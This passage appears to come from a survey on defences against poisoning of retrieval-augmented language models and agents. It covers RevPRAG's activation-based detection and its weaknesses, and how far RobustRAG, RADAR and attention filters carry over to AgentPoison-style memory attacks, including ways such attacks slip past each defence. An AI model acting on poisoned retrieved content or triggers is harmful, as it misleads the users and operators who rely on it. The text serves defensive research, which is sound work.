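*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) detects poisoned answers from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. It records them at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. It trains a neural network to place the activations of correct answers close together and those of poisoned answers elsewhere. To classify a new answer, it finds the closest of about 100 labelled examples and gives the answer the same label.

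Across three datasets and five models, RevPRAG caught 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of correct ones. On HotpotQA, its detection rate stayed above 96% whether one or all five of the retrieved texts were poisoned. This is an advantage over RobustRAG and the attention filter, which need most of the retrieved texts to be clean so that they can compare the poisoned ones against them.

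However, the test was easier than normal use. Tan and colleagues compared correct answers based on accurate texts with false answers based on poisoned ones. They left out ordinary mistakes and correct answers given despite poisoned texts, which a real system would also produce. When Ren and colleagues re-ran RevPRAG on their own questions, including failed attacks, its AUC was only 0.71 to 0.75.

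RevPRAG requires access to the model's activations, so it suits companies that run their own models. It flags an answer but does not correct it. If the system then refuses to reply, an attacker who only wanted to stop the system from answering has succeeded. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their code could lead to adaptive attacks, but their main experiments do not include one.

### Agents that imitate retrieved examples

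All the results above come from question answering, and most of these defences would be hard to transfer to an agent. RobustRAG's keyword rule and RADAR compare short answers. A driving agent could perhaps vote on whether to stop, but two correct programs for a health-record query may share few keywords, and programs do not imply or contradict each other as statements do.

A vote would also need a clean majority. If the system retrieved all the poisoned entries from AgentPoison's experiments, k would have to be at least 5 for the health agent, 9 for the question-answering agent and 41 for the driving agent. The clean examples might also be of little use, because the trigger moves the query away from the ordinary records it would normally match. Adding correct records to the memory would therefore do little unless their embeddings were in the region where the trigger moves the query.

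Attention is a less reliable signal in an agent. Choudhary and colleagues tested only attacks whose passages contain or strongly imply the false answer, and they limit their claims to those attacks. An agent that copies one good example may pay as much attention to it as to a poisoned one, so the filter could remove the most useful record. When AgentPoison's records fill every retrieval slot, attention may be spread evenly across them, and the filter may not detect the attack.

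RevPRAG's approach is the easiest to adapt because it needs neither short answers nor clean passages for comparison. It also worked on open-ended questions, with detection rates of 98% or more. An operator would have to retrain it on normal and poisoned runs of their own agent, and it might still miss an attack with a new trigger or a different harmful action.
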